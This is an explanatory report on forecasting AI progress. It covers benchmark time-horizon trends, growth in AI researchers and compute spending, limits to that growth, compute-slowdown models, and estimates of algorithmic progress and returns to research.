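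Results from a new version of a benchmark are hard to compare with results from the old one. Seven systems had time horizons measured on both the original METR tasks and the January set, and a doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would take about 31 systems. A forecaster who joins the two series without adjustment could mistake a change in the tasks for faster progress.

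Costa also found that 52 of the 71 main measurements (73%) came from METR. Those 52 share the same tasks and grading methods, so an error in either could affect them all. METR's share is somewhat inflated because Costa selected the systems partly for an analysis that relied on METR's data. Still, few other organizations have measured the same ability for long enough to check METR's trend.

The missing compute figures matter most for models that estimate ability from compute. A forecaster who plots time horizons against release dates doesn't need them, and Costa accepts that such a forecast may be useful. Costa recommends that forecasters state which version of the benchmark they used and how the AI was set up, and decide in advance how to score the forecast.

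The AI Futures Project had answered this kind of criticism in its first update of 2026. It agreed that the time-horizon trend has flaws, but considered it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Someone who rejects the trend still needs another way to estimate a date, and intuition about AI has the same problems with thresholds and unrepresentative tasks, without a doubling time that anyone can check. Cotra's forecast for 2026 partly supports the group. The long-run trend and Cotra's judgment-based adjustment were both too low, while the trend since 2024 would have done better. But choosing that trend in January would also have taken judgment, because it was based on only two years of data.

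## Measuring and projecting research effort

Extending a trend in time horizons or revenue works only if the effort behind it keeps growing as it has. A forecaster can check this by measuring researchers, spending and compute, and estimating how long each can keep growing. None of these measures is very good, and the three grow at quite different rates.

### Researchers

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers. Davidson's sources in 2021 implied that the number of researchers was growing by anywhere from 3% to 21% a year. A hundredfold increase would take 156 years at 3% and 24 years at 21%. Davidson assumed annual growth of 11% until 2036 and 4% after that.

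The range was so wide partly because people were measuring effort by counting papers and conference attendees. Paper counts rise when universities reward publishing and fall when companies become secretive. Attendance depends on the size of the venue and on whether people can join online. Neither count is much of a guide to research effort at the few companies that build the most capable systems.

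Staff numbers at those companies, which come from company statements and press reports, are more useful. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts annual staff growth at twofold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a lower figure for OpenAI, 1.6-fold, taken from Epoch AI. Over five years, OpenAI's staff would grow about tenfold at the lower rate and 32-fold at the higher one.

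The most recent headcount figures are rough. *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* (2026), a recruiting guide that cites CNBC, reports that Anthropic grew from 240 employees in early 2023 to between 3,000 and 5,000 in May 2026, a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 per year. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026.

The main error in using AI companies' headcount to measure research effort is that many of their employees are not researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found a fast increase in sales and other "go-to-market" jobs. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database includes OpenAI's support staff, but people doing the same work for DeepMind may be on Google's payroll and so be left out. Company figures also overstate the growth of the whole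 field, because a researcher who leaves a university for Anthropic increases Anthropic's headcount without increasing the number of researchers in the world.

Staff numbers also leave out the work AI does for each researcher. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

### Spending and computing power

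Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. These figures come from company filings and press reports.

Spending data is easier to find than data on computing power, but the relationship between the two changes. Chips have historically delivered about 30% more computation per dollar each year, so growth in spending usually understates growth in compute. In 2026 a shortage had the opposite effect, raising prices for renting AI chips by about 30% by May, and Anthropic paid much more for short-term capacity than under its long contracts. Total expenses are an even worse measure because they include costs unrelated to compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the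 third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter, and that the company cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity.

Electrical power is a more direct measure. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these capacities into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of computing power. OpenAI's total rose from about 100,000 to 1.7 million in two years, roughly quadrupling each year. Computing power grew faster than power capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt.

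| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies allocate their chips. If capacity grows fourfold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is only six months off. The growth rates are a bigger problem because only OpenAI, of the five labs, has disclosed its capacity over time.

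Worldwide figures are a poor substitute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest goes to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The world total is also growing more slowly. It grew about threefold in 2025 and 2.6-fold over the latest year in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

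### Experiments, training runs and customers

AI companies use much of their compute to serve customers, so their total compute overstates their research effort. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development (R&D), which includes training, and half to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on compute to serve users that year, based on press reports of the company's near-final projections.

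The share of a company's compute that goes to research can change quickly. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If half of that $16 billion went to R&D, its spending on R&D compute would have grown only 60% in a year when its total computing power quadrupled. The two figures come from different reports and may not cover the same costs, but a forecaster who treats all of a company's compute as research could easily overestimate the growth of effort.

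Forecasters use training compute more than any other measure of research effort. It has been growing 4- to 5-fold a year, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the trend still holds. The measure also leaves out most R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models.

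For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took R&D spending from share-offering documents. They estimated what training each released model would have cost from the number of operations, the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice and the hourly price of a chip. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million if chips reach a quarter of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour. Across the main ranges Denain and Wu considered for speed and price, that run could cost from $12 million to $56 million. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

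Data from three companies, covering about a year each, isn't enough to determine whether the split of compute between final training runs and experiments is stable. If it is, training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, and either can be used to estimate the growth of the other. If companies are moving compute from final runs into experiments, growth in the size of the largest run understates the growth of research effort.

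The choice of measure has a large effect on the date.

| Measure | Growth per year | Years to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 11% | 44 |
| OpenAI's staff | 1.6- to 2-fold | 7–10 |
| Anthropic's staff | 2.4-fold | 5.3 |
| World AI compute | 2.6-fold | 4.8 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4-fold | 3.3 |
| Largest training run | 4.5-fold | 3.1 |

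These rates can all be right, but the forecaster has to use the one for the unit in which they measure difficulty. Someone who thinks a milestone needs a hundred times as many researcher-years, but applies the growth rate of training compute, will get a date several years too early.

### Effort on a single step

Total effort can grow quickly while very little of it goes to the step holding up a milestone. Companies put most of their effort into methods that already work, because those reliably improve the next product. If total research grows fourfold a year but the share spent on continual learning halves, work on continual learning only doubles each year.

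A problem's share of research effort can also rise. If a company raises the share for continual learning from 1% to 10% because it sees this as the main obstacle, the effect is the same as 1.7 years of fourfold annual growth. A missing breakthrough could therefore start to get far more attention just as the lack of it starts to hold companies back.

There is little evidence on how companies divide their effort between scaling up existing methods and looking for new ones. Denain and Wu's breakdown of OpenAI's spending puts scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research in one category, so any figure for the share that goes to new approaches is a guess. Job advertisements give some hints. For example, a group of openings in robotics suggests plans beyond chatbots. But companies can also move existing staff to a new problem without advertising.

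Another problem is that companies often do the same work, so adding up their effort overstates the useful total. The five developers in the table had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, but if they had all run the same experiments, the useful total would have been OpenAI's 1.7 million. Even in this extreme case, the overcount equals less than a year of fourfold annual growth, and it doesn't affect the growth rate as long as the overlap stays the same.

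Companies that trail the leaders add even less, since they can copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Much of the trailing companies' effort probably goes into matching what others have already achieved.

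Secrecy makes these estimates harder to correct. Companies keep their compute figures, their methods and some of their models secret, so an outsider may still count a step as incomplete months after a company has finished it.

### How long the growth can last

Chip production already limits how fast the world's compute can grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the two bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025: advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Supply is still growing quickly, though. The total computing power of Google's own AI chips shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

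A company's compute can grow faster than the world's if the company takes a bigger share. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considered a case where they have 20%, their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold. They would double their share in about two and a half years and use about 80% of the world's compute within five. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year, they would reach 80% in a little over three years, around the middle of 2029. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

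More money could speed up that supply, but spending is already very high. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the giant cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. That spending has been growing about 70% a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, spending on equipment and buildings at five of the largest companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to draw on savings or borrow.

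Industry-wide spending is close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. If chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year, quadrupling total compute each year would eventually require spending to triple annually. Spending would then rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $9 trillion in 2029, or around 8% of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

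Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September, and Epoch AI's case study concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the company's expansion. Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of this falls before the end of 2030. But if Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from the present $40 billion, it would spend that much by the autumn of 2028. To stay on trend, it would have to commit far more than it has so far.

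Revenue would have to pay for most of this. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. If it tripled every year, it would match the size of the present world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI will have transformed the economy. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, but 47% a quarter is still almost fivefold growth a year.

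Power and money are likely to become limits at about the same time. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, tripling it again in 2028 would bring the company to 36, more than the 29.6 gigawatts that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts for all AI data centers. A gigawatt of data center costs about $38 billion up front, so the additional 24 would cost roughly $900 billion, nearly as much as the entire industry now spends in a year.

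The supply of staff seems to be the least urgent limit. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* predicts no hard limit on staff numbers before 2033. That forecast may be too optimistic for the very best researchers, whom companies mostly hire from one another.

None of these limits would stop progress. Even if spending stayed constant, companies would keep adding chips for years, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could keep experimenting. But the fourfold growth of the past few years is unlikely to last much beyond 2029 unless AI has changed the economy by then, so forecasts that extend it into the 2030s probably put transformative AI too early.

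### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much such a slowdown would delay AI milestones. They assume that METR's time horizon depends only on effective compute, so it grows with training compute and with better algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments limited only by compute, so adding researchers, whether human or AI, would make no difference. The model therefore rules out AI improving its own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

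Two equations follow. In both, growth means the growth rate of the logarithm, so halving a growth rate of fourfold a year leaves twofold.

horizon growth = γ × (training compute growth + algorithm growth)

algorithm growth = (λ / β) × experimental compute growth

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%. The parameter λ describes how much running more experiments speeds up algorithmic progress, and β describes how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. The second equation holds once research has settled into steady growth, which happens within months when compute is growing this fast.

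If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into

horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ / β) × R&D compute growth

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that γ must have been constant too, and that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

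They estimate γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ / β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If R&D compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, the trend METR originally reported. If compute grows twofold a year, the horizon doubles every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon within each group of results, and about 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The fit is good over four orders of magnitude, but it rests on only two families, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The line also flattened a little at the top. The researchers do not consider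 the evidence decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press in September 2025. They show compute growing at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. With this slowdown, an AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the work falls after the slowdown begins. Suppose growth halves two years from now. A milestone that was three years away will have one year of work left at that point, which will take two years, so it arrives one year late. A milestone that was five years away will have three years of work left and arrive three years late.

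The delays also grow if each increase in compute yields a smaller gain than the last, as the flattening in the data might suggest. In a version with such diminishing gains, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two. Allowing human researchers to contribute has a much smaller effect. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

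The most doubtful assumption is that research by AI makes no difference. If AI can find better algorithms without a matching increase in experiments, a compute slowdown will cause a shorter delay than these figures imply. The AI Futures Project's evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up research.

Recent data also fit poorly with strict proportionality. METR's doubling time was 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. For compute alone to explain the change, its growth would have had to rise from fourfold a year to about 21-fold, but OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Developers' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning may explain some of the difference. The proportional rule is more believable as an average over many years than as a forecast for the next two.

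### A deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies might also deliberately slow AI development. A forecaster can treat this like a chip shortage, as a period in which effort grows more slowly. If an agreement cuts compute growth to a fraction f of its normal rate for k years, it delays every later milestone by (1 − f) × k years, provided nobody makes up the lost growth afterward. For example, halving the growth rate for two years causes a one-year delay.

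The agreement's effect depends on which effort it covers. A cap on the largest training runs would stop the growth of training compute but not limit experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, this would cut the growth rate of the time horizon by about half, so it would double every 14 months instead of every seven. The slowdown would be smaller if companies used the spare chips for more experiments.

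The proportional rule overestimates the delay from a short freeze on all R&D compute. Under the rule, horizon growth would fall to zero, but researchers could keep finding better algorithms with their existing chips. These improvements would gradually get harder to find.

If only one company slows down, the effect is small. A rival four months behind would reach the leader's position four months later, and from then on the most advanced AI would improve at the rival's pace. The forecaster should lower the projected effort of the leading companies as a group only if all of them are likely to slow down.

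Many published forecasts leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, as Lifland and colleagues did when they said they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Readers can adjust for this themselves. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance of reaching that milestone by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%.

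## Working out how much progress effort buys

Whitfill and colleagues calculated the delay from a compute slowdown without separately estimating how much algorithmic progress research effort produces. They assumed that growth in training compute and experiment compute would slow together, so they could estimate the relationship between compute growth and time-horizon growth directly from past data. A forecaster who expects training compute, experiment compute and the number of researchers to grow at different rates needs to estimate the effect of research effort separately.

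### The Jones equation

The usual starting point is an equation for how research produces ideas, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

In AI forecasting, A is usually algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much training compute to reach the same ability. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per year. L is the number of researchers, or research effort more generally, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

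The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Economists call λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, a name that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers make bigger improvements, and if it is negative, the easy ideas are running out. When φ is 0, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. A fixed number of researchers can keep A growing by a constant percentage only if φ is 1.

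Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g = δ × L^λ × A^(φ−1). Suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate n. The term L^λ then grows at the rate λn, while A^(φ−1) shrinks at the rate (1 − φ)g. Growth is steady when the two cancel out, so

g = λn / (1 − φ)

As in the previous section, these are growth rates of the logarithm. If φ is below 1, growth settles toward this rate whatever its starting value. The ratio λ / (1 − φ) is called the returns to research, and Whitfill and colleagues' equations write it as λ / β, where β = 1 − φ. With returns of 2, each doubling of effort eventually brings two doublings of efficiency.

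Suppose a milestone needs algorithms 100 times as efficient as today's, λ is 1, and the number of researchers has been doubling every year for a long time. Efficiency then doubles every year if φ is 0 and quadruples every year if φ is 0.5.

| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers keep doubling every year | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| The number of researchers stops growing today | 143 years | 13 years |

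The choice of φ changes the wait by a factor of two while effort is growing, and by a factor of 11 once effort stops growing.

### Ideas get harder to find

Outside AI, φ seems to be well below 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared growth with the number of researchers behind it in various industries, products and firms. Research productivity, or growth per researcher, was falling sharply everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

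Chip density doubled about 20 times over those decades, while research effort doubled a little over four times, so the returns to research were nearly 5. Each doubling of density needed only about 16% more researchers than the last. Falling productivity shows that φ is below 1, so progress would slow if effort stopped growing. People sometimes mistakenly treat it as evidence that the returns are low.

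### How fast algorithms improve

Forecasters have to measure A before they can apply the equation to AI. The ImageNet study that Davidson used did this for image recognition by tracking the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. That compute fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Language models are harder to compare because developers change the size, the data and the algorithms at once. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. They assumed that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time, which Parker Whitfill has argued could make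 the estimated progress up to nine times too fast.

A simpler method is to pick a level of ability and track how the least compute any model has needed to reach it falls over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used this method on models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate, those figures include post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text. Few models reach any given level, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244-million-fold in a year.

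Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress as the growth left over after accounting for compute. METR's time horizon had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. From how the horizon rises with training compute in models that share the same algorithms, they inferred that effective compute had been growing about 14-fold a year. Actual compute had been growing about fourfold a year, which leaves about 3.5-fold for algorithms. Any error in the compute figures therefore directly affects this estimate.

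Prices give another estimate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who looked only at open models to control for competition and divided out the falling price of hardware. They estimated progress at about threefold a year. But in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed.

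In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviewed this literature and guessed that progress across all training was tenfold a year, much faster than his own paper had found. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet study | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Not given |
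| Ho and colleagues | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly initial training, from time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| MIRI | Mostly initial training, 2023–2025; overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | Not given |
| Epoch AI | All training; Ho's guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

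The gap between threefold and tenfold algorithmic progress a year matters less while compute is growing quickly. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute rises a thousandfold in 2.7 years at the lower rate and 1.8 years at the higher one. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the same rise would take 6.3 years at the lower rate and 3 years at the higher one.

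Some of the measured gains come from better data rather than better algorithms. Ho points out that tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. Developers have replaced raw web text with carefully filtered text and text generated by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so part of the apparent gain comes from that earlier training.

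### Gains that depend on scale

The estimates also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at any scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements of the period. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, they made a model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. Even with generous allowances for improvements that could not be tested, the total gain was under 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

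Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gains in the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the amounts of training compute used in 2023, they estimate that the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Developers also learned to divide compute better between larger models and more data, which saved another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold, of which the Transformer and the better division of compute account for 88% on a logarithmic scale.

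If this is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries is two discoveries that became more valuable as developers spent more on compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of Transformers that use more compute every year but keep the same design. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a plainer Transformer.

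The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The experiments with LSTMs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the results for 2023 compute budgets extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in their data and found it negligible, though published models differ in so many ways that they could easily have missed it. Scale also can't explain why AI kept improving in the year before Ho's review, when training compute had not grown much; better data is a more likely explanation.

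It is risky for a forecaster to assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the available compute caps the gains from better algorithms. Once AI reaches that cap, it stops improving, however many good ideas researchers have. More hopefully, the paper suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and that they might look for different ones if it didn't.

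### Returns to software research

If algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the returns to research are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the number of researchers, the compute for experiments and algorithmic efficiency all triple every year. That gives returns of ln(3) / ln(3), or 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did a similar calculation for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Compute took about two-thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight. In logarithms, effort grew by

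0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

or about 3.2-fold a year. They took efficiency to be growing threefold, or 1.1 in logarithms, and 1.1 / 1.15 gives returns of about 0.95. Whitfill and colleagues used this figure to check how much human researchers would change their results.

The answer depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress that goes into it.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Returns to research |
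|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | 2.6 |

Every row uses the same figures for effort, and every rate comes from the estimates above. Effort may have grown faster than these figures show, because they leave out the compute that companies use to run AI coding agents. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run these agents rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

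Ho and Whitfill also tried counting papers to measure effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modeling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives their central estimates of the returns in the three fields as between 1.2 and 1.9. Paper counts are a poor measure because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. The OpenAI calculation has the same problem because it leaves out academic research that the company learned from. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at companies, so including it would raise the estimated returns.

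The best data are for computer chess, for which *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates returns of 0.825. The paper also finds that dividing one growth rate by the other, as in the calculations above, probably gives much too high a figure for chess. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 for software and allows for about tenfold uncertainty.

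If effort grows threefold a year, a hundredfold gain in efficiency takes 5.1 years with returns of 0.825 and 2.2 years with returns of 1.9. The difference would matter much more if AI took over the research, because progress could then keep accelerating on its own if returns were above 1. But some of the gains that all these estimates attribute to research may have come from larger training runs. To the extent that Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the true returns are lower.

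### Whether researchers can replace compute

These calculations combine researchers and compute into a single quantity called effort. That is reasonable while both are growing, but a forecaster who expects compute to become scarce needs to know whether more researchers could make up for the shortage. They might, by designing better experiments and wasting fewer, but they would still need some compute to test their ideas.

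Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two are good substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of one limits what the other can do. At 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

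The usual formula for effective research effort, with equal weights on compute K and labor L, is

(½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. Suppose K and L both start at 1, and labor then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit |
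| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whether σ is 0.83 or 1 hardly matters for a tenfold increase in labor, but it matters a great deal for a millionfold increase. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives a limit of about 30 when σ is 0.83, which is consistent with the equal weights used here. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, the limit is less than 8.

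These are gains in effort, and progress speeds up by less because some work is duplicated. If σ is 1 and λ is 0.5, ten times the labor makes progress only 1.8 times as fast. Coordination may be a worse problem when there are many researchers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by how well they can divide up their work and combine the results.

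Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If compute per employee rises by 2% whenever that ratio rises by 1%, σ is 2.

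Their estimate was 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like good substitutes. But experiments may have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs to be informative, in which case the useful input is the number of such experiments a company can run, not its total compute. When they changed the model to assume this, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

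The two versions disagree because they imply opposite trends in prices. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a smaller share of their money on wages, as we would expect if they were replacing researchers with compute. But the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't work without experiments.

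The version based on raw compute has better data. But accounting for the size of the largest training runs completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

Neither estimate is very reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it were constant, but if it varied, it could distort both estimates. The second estimate is especially doubtful, because a constant fraction implies that every company had enough compute for the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Their headcounts also include staff who weren't researchers, and they estimated many wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

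The disagreement is over how large an experiment has to be. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small experiments can miss the most important improvements, because an algorithm that is a little better at small scale may be far better at large scale. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and more research could make them better at it.

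The historical evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of compute or researchers would hold back AI progress. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either obviously halting progress, so raw compute and labor are probably not strong complements. This is much weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, because the number a company can run may have changed very little.

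### Why the numbers are hard to pin down

Better data on the past would not settle all of this, because researchers and compute have grown together. OpenAI's figures give returns of 1.1 / 1.3, or 0.85, if only compute matters, and 1.1 / 0.85, or 1.3, if only staff matter. Both assumptions fit a history in which efficiency tripled every year, but they lead to very different forecasts if compute stops growing while staff keep growing 2.3-fold a year. In that case, efficiency keeps tripling every year if only staff matter, while its growth dwindles toward zero if only compute matters. With two-thirds of the weight on compute and σ at 1, efficiency growth eventually falls to about 1.3-fold a year.

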